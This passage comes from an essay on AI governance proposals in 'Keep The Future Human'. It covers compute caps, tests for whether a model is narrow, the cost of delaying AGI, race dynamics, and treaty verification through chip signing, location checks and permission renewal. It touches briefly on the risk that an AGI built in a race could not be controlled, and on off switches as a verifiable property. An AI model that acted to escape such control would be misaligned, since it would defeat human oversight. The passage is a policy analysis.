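operations. This is less than a quarter of the threshold, although the models could answer questions about a wide range of subjects. As training methods improve, more general models will fall below any fixed line. A regulator can use computation to decide which models to examine first, but has to test what a model can do to find out whether it is narrow.

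That test has its own problems. Aguirre lists MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, as strongly general. Its method learned chess, Go and dozens of video games, but each trained network played only one of them. A regulator could therefore call MuZero general after examining the method, or narrow after examining a single network. Distillation causes a similar problem. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, the total for a small specialist trained on a huge model's answers includes the huge model's training, so the specialist might exceed a limit that it would easily meet by itself.

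El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that lobbying by makers of large models left some specialised systems more restricted under the AI Act than general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom to operate on an eye than an eye surgeon has. The analogy is a little unfair, because much of the Act regulates uses. A system that ranks job applicants faces strict rules because of what it does, whether the model inside is narrow or general. Their complaint is stronger for a general model whose developer hasn't declared any dangerous use, because customers can think of one later.

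### What would people give up?

In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that tools could provide nearly everything people want from AI. He writes that we already have nuclear physicists, so physics needs better instruments for them more than it needs an artificial physicist. He also thinks existing models are far from fully used. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who guessed that models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained anything larger.

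Keep The Future Human says that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, and calls this "a real cost". But it argues that waiting is still better, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits of AGI later if researchers learned to build it safely, while a disaster might be permanent.

A critic can reply that "almost everyone" leaves out the people who die in the meantime. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that faster research might cure. If AGI would bring cures ten years sooner, a great many people would die because of the delay. How strong this reply is depends on how much of the work tools could do without AGI, and on how much of the delay comes from clinical trials and factories, which a more intelligent system couldn't speed up as easily. The deaths also have to be weighed against the probability of disaster, about which experts disagree enormously.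 Someone who puts it at one in ten has good reason to wait, but someone who thinks it negligible does not.

Permitted tools would bring their own dangers. The chapter lists help with chemical weapons, fraud by machines that impersonate people, lost jobs, and advertising tailored to each person's weaknesses. Aguirre thinks competent institutions could probably manage these risks if the tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so meeting that condition would now require more restraint than when he set it.

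### Companies and countries

A company that limits itself to narrow systems may lose business to one that doesn't. To automate 20 office tasks with specialist models, it might need 20 sets of labelled examples and engineers to maintain 20 systems, while a rival using a general model could write 20 prompts. The specialist models might make fewer mistakes, but customers will often accept the cheaper product unless they can see the mistakes or someone has to pay for them. Strict liability is meant to make developers pay, which would help specialist models compete.

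Generality could also be very profitable. Aguirre describes companies as competing for a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output by replacing human workers. Bengio and colleagues argue that this competition favours systems that are more autonomous as well as more capable. They see global coordination as the only way to escape it, and hope countries would find it easier to agree if safer systems offered many of the same benefits.

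Governments face a similar problem. If one country builds only narrow systems and another builds AGI, the second might gain a decisive military advantage. Keep The Future Human argues that winning such a race would be worthless because nobody could control the resulting system. It recommends that the United States instead spend the money on secure software, controls built into chips, and methods for proving that an AI system has properties such as a working off switch.

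People who disagree about this race often disagree about whether the winner could stay in control. If the winner could, a country that held back alone would be taking a serious risk. Otherwise, each country would have a selfish reason to hold back, even without a treaty. But leaders would have to believe this, and a government that was only 80% sure might still race in case its rival was right. Aguirre notes that armies have chosen not to create genetically engineered soldiers, although doing so is probably possible, but he concedes that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record.

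### Checking that others comply

A treaty would be easier to accept if each side could check that the other was complying. Large computations need specialised chips that only a few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Aguirre therefore thinks inspectors could do much of their work through a handful of companies, without reading anyone's data.

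The chips themselves could help. Each could contain a secret digital key for signing messages, and an inspector could use the signed replies to check the chip's location. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be no more than 150 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. Chips could also block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their permission.

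Hardware controls would gradually become less effective as chips and training methods improved. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the best general models improved at the same rate, five years of progress would reduce the requirement by a factor of 2.5⁵, or about 98. A developer could then match today's 10^27-operation model with about 10^25 operations. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap until it affected small clusters of chips or even single chips, which would intrude more on ordinary computing. Aguirre accepts this but argues that the caps would still provide extra time.

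Computation is also much easier to verify than narrowness. Chips can record that someone performed 10^24 operations, but the record doesn't show whether the resulting model only predicts the weather or can do almost any office job. To enforce a rule that permitted only narrow systems, inspectors would have to test the models, including for abilities that a little more training could restore. Rival governments might agree to let each other count chips long before they agreed to let each other test their models.
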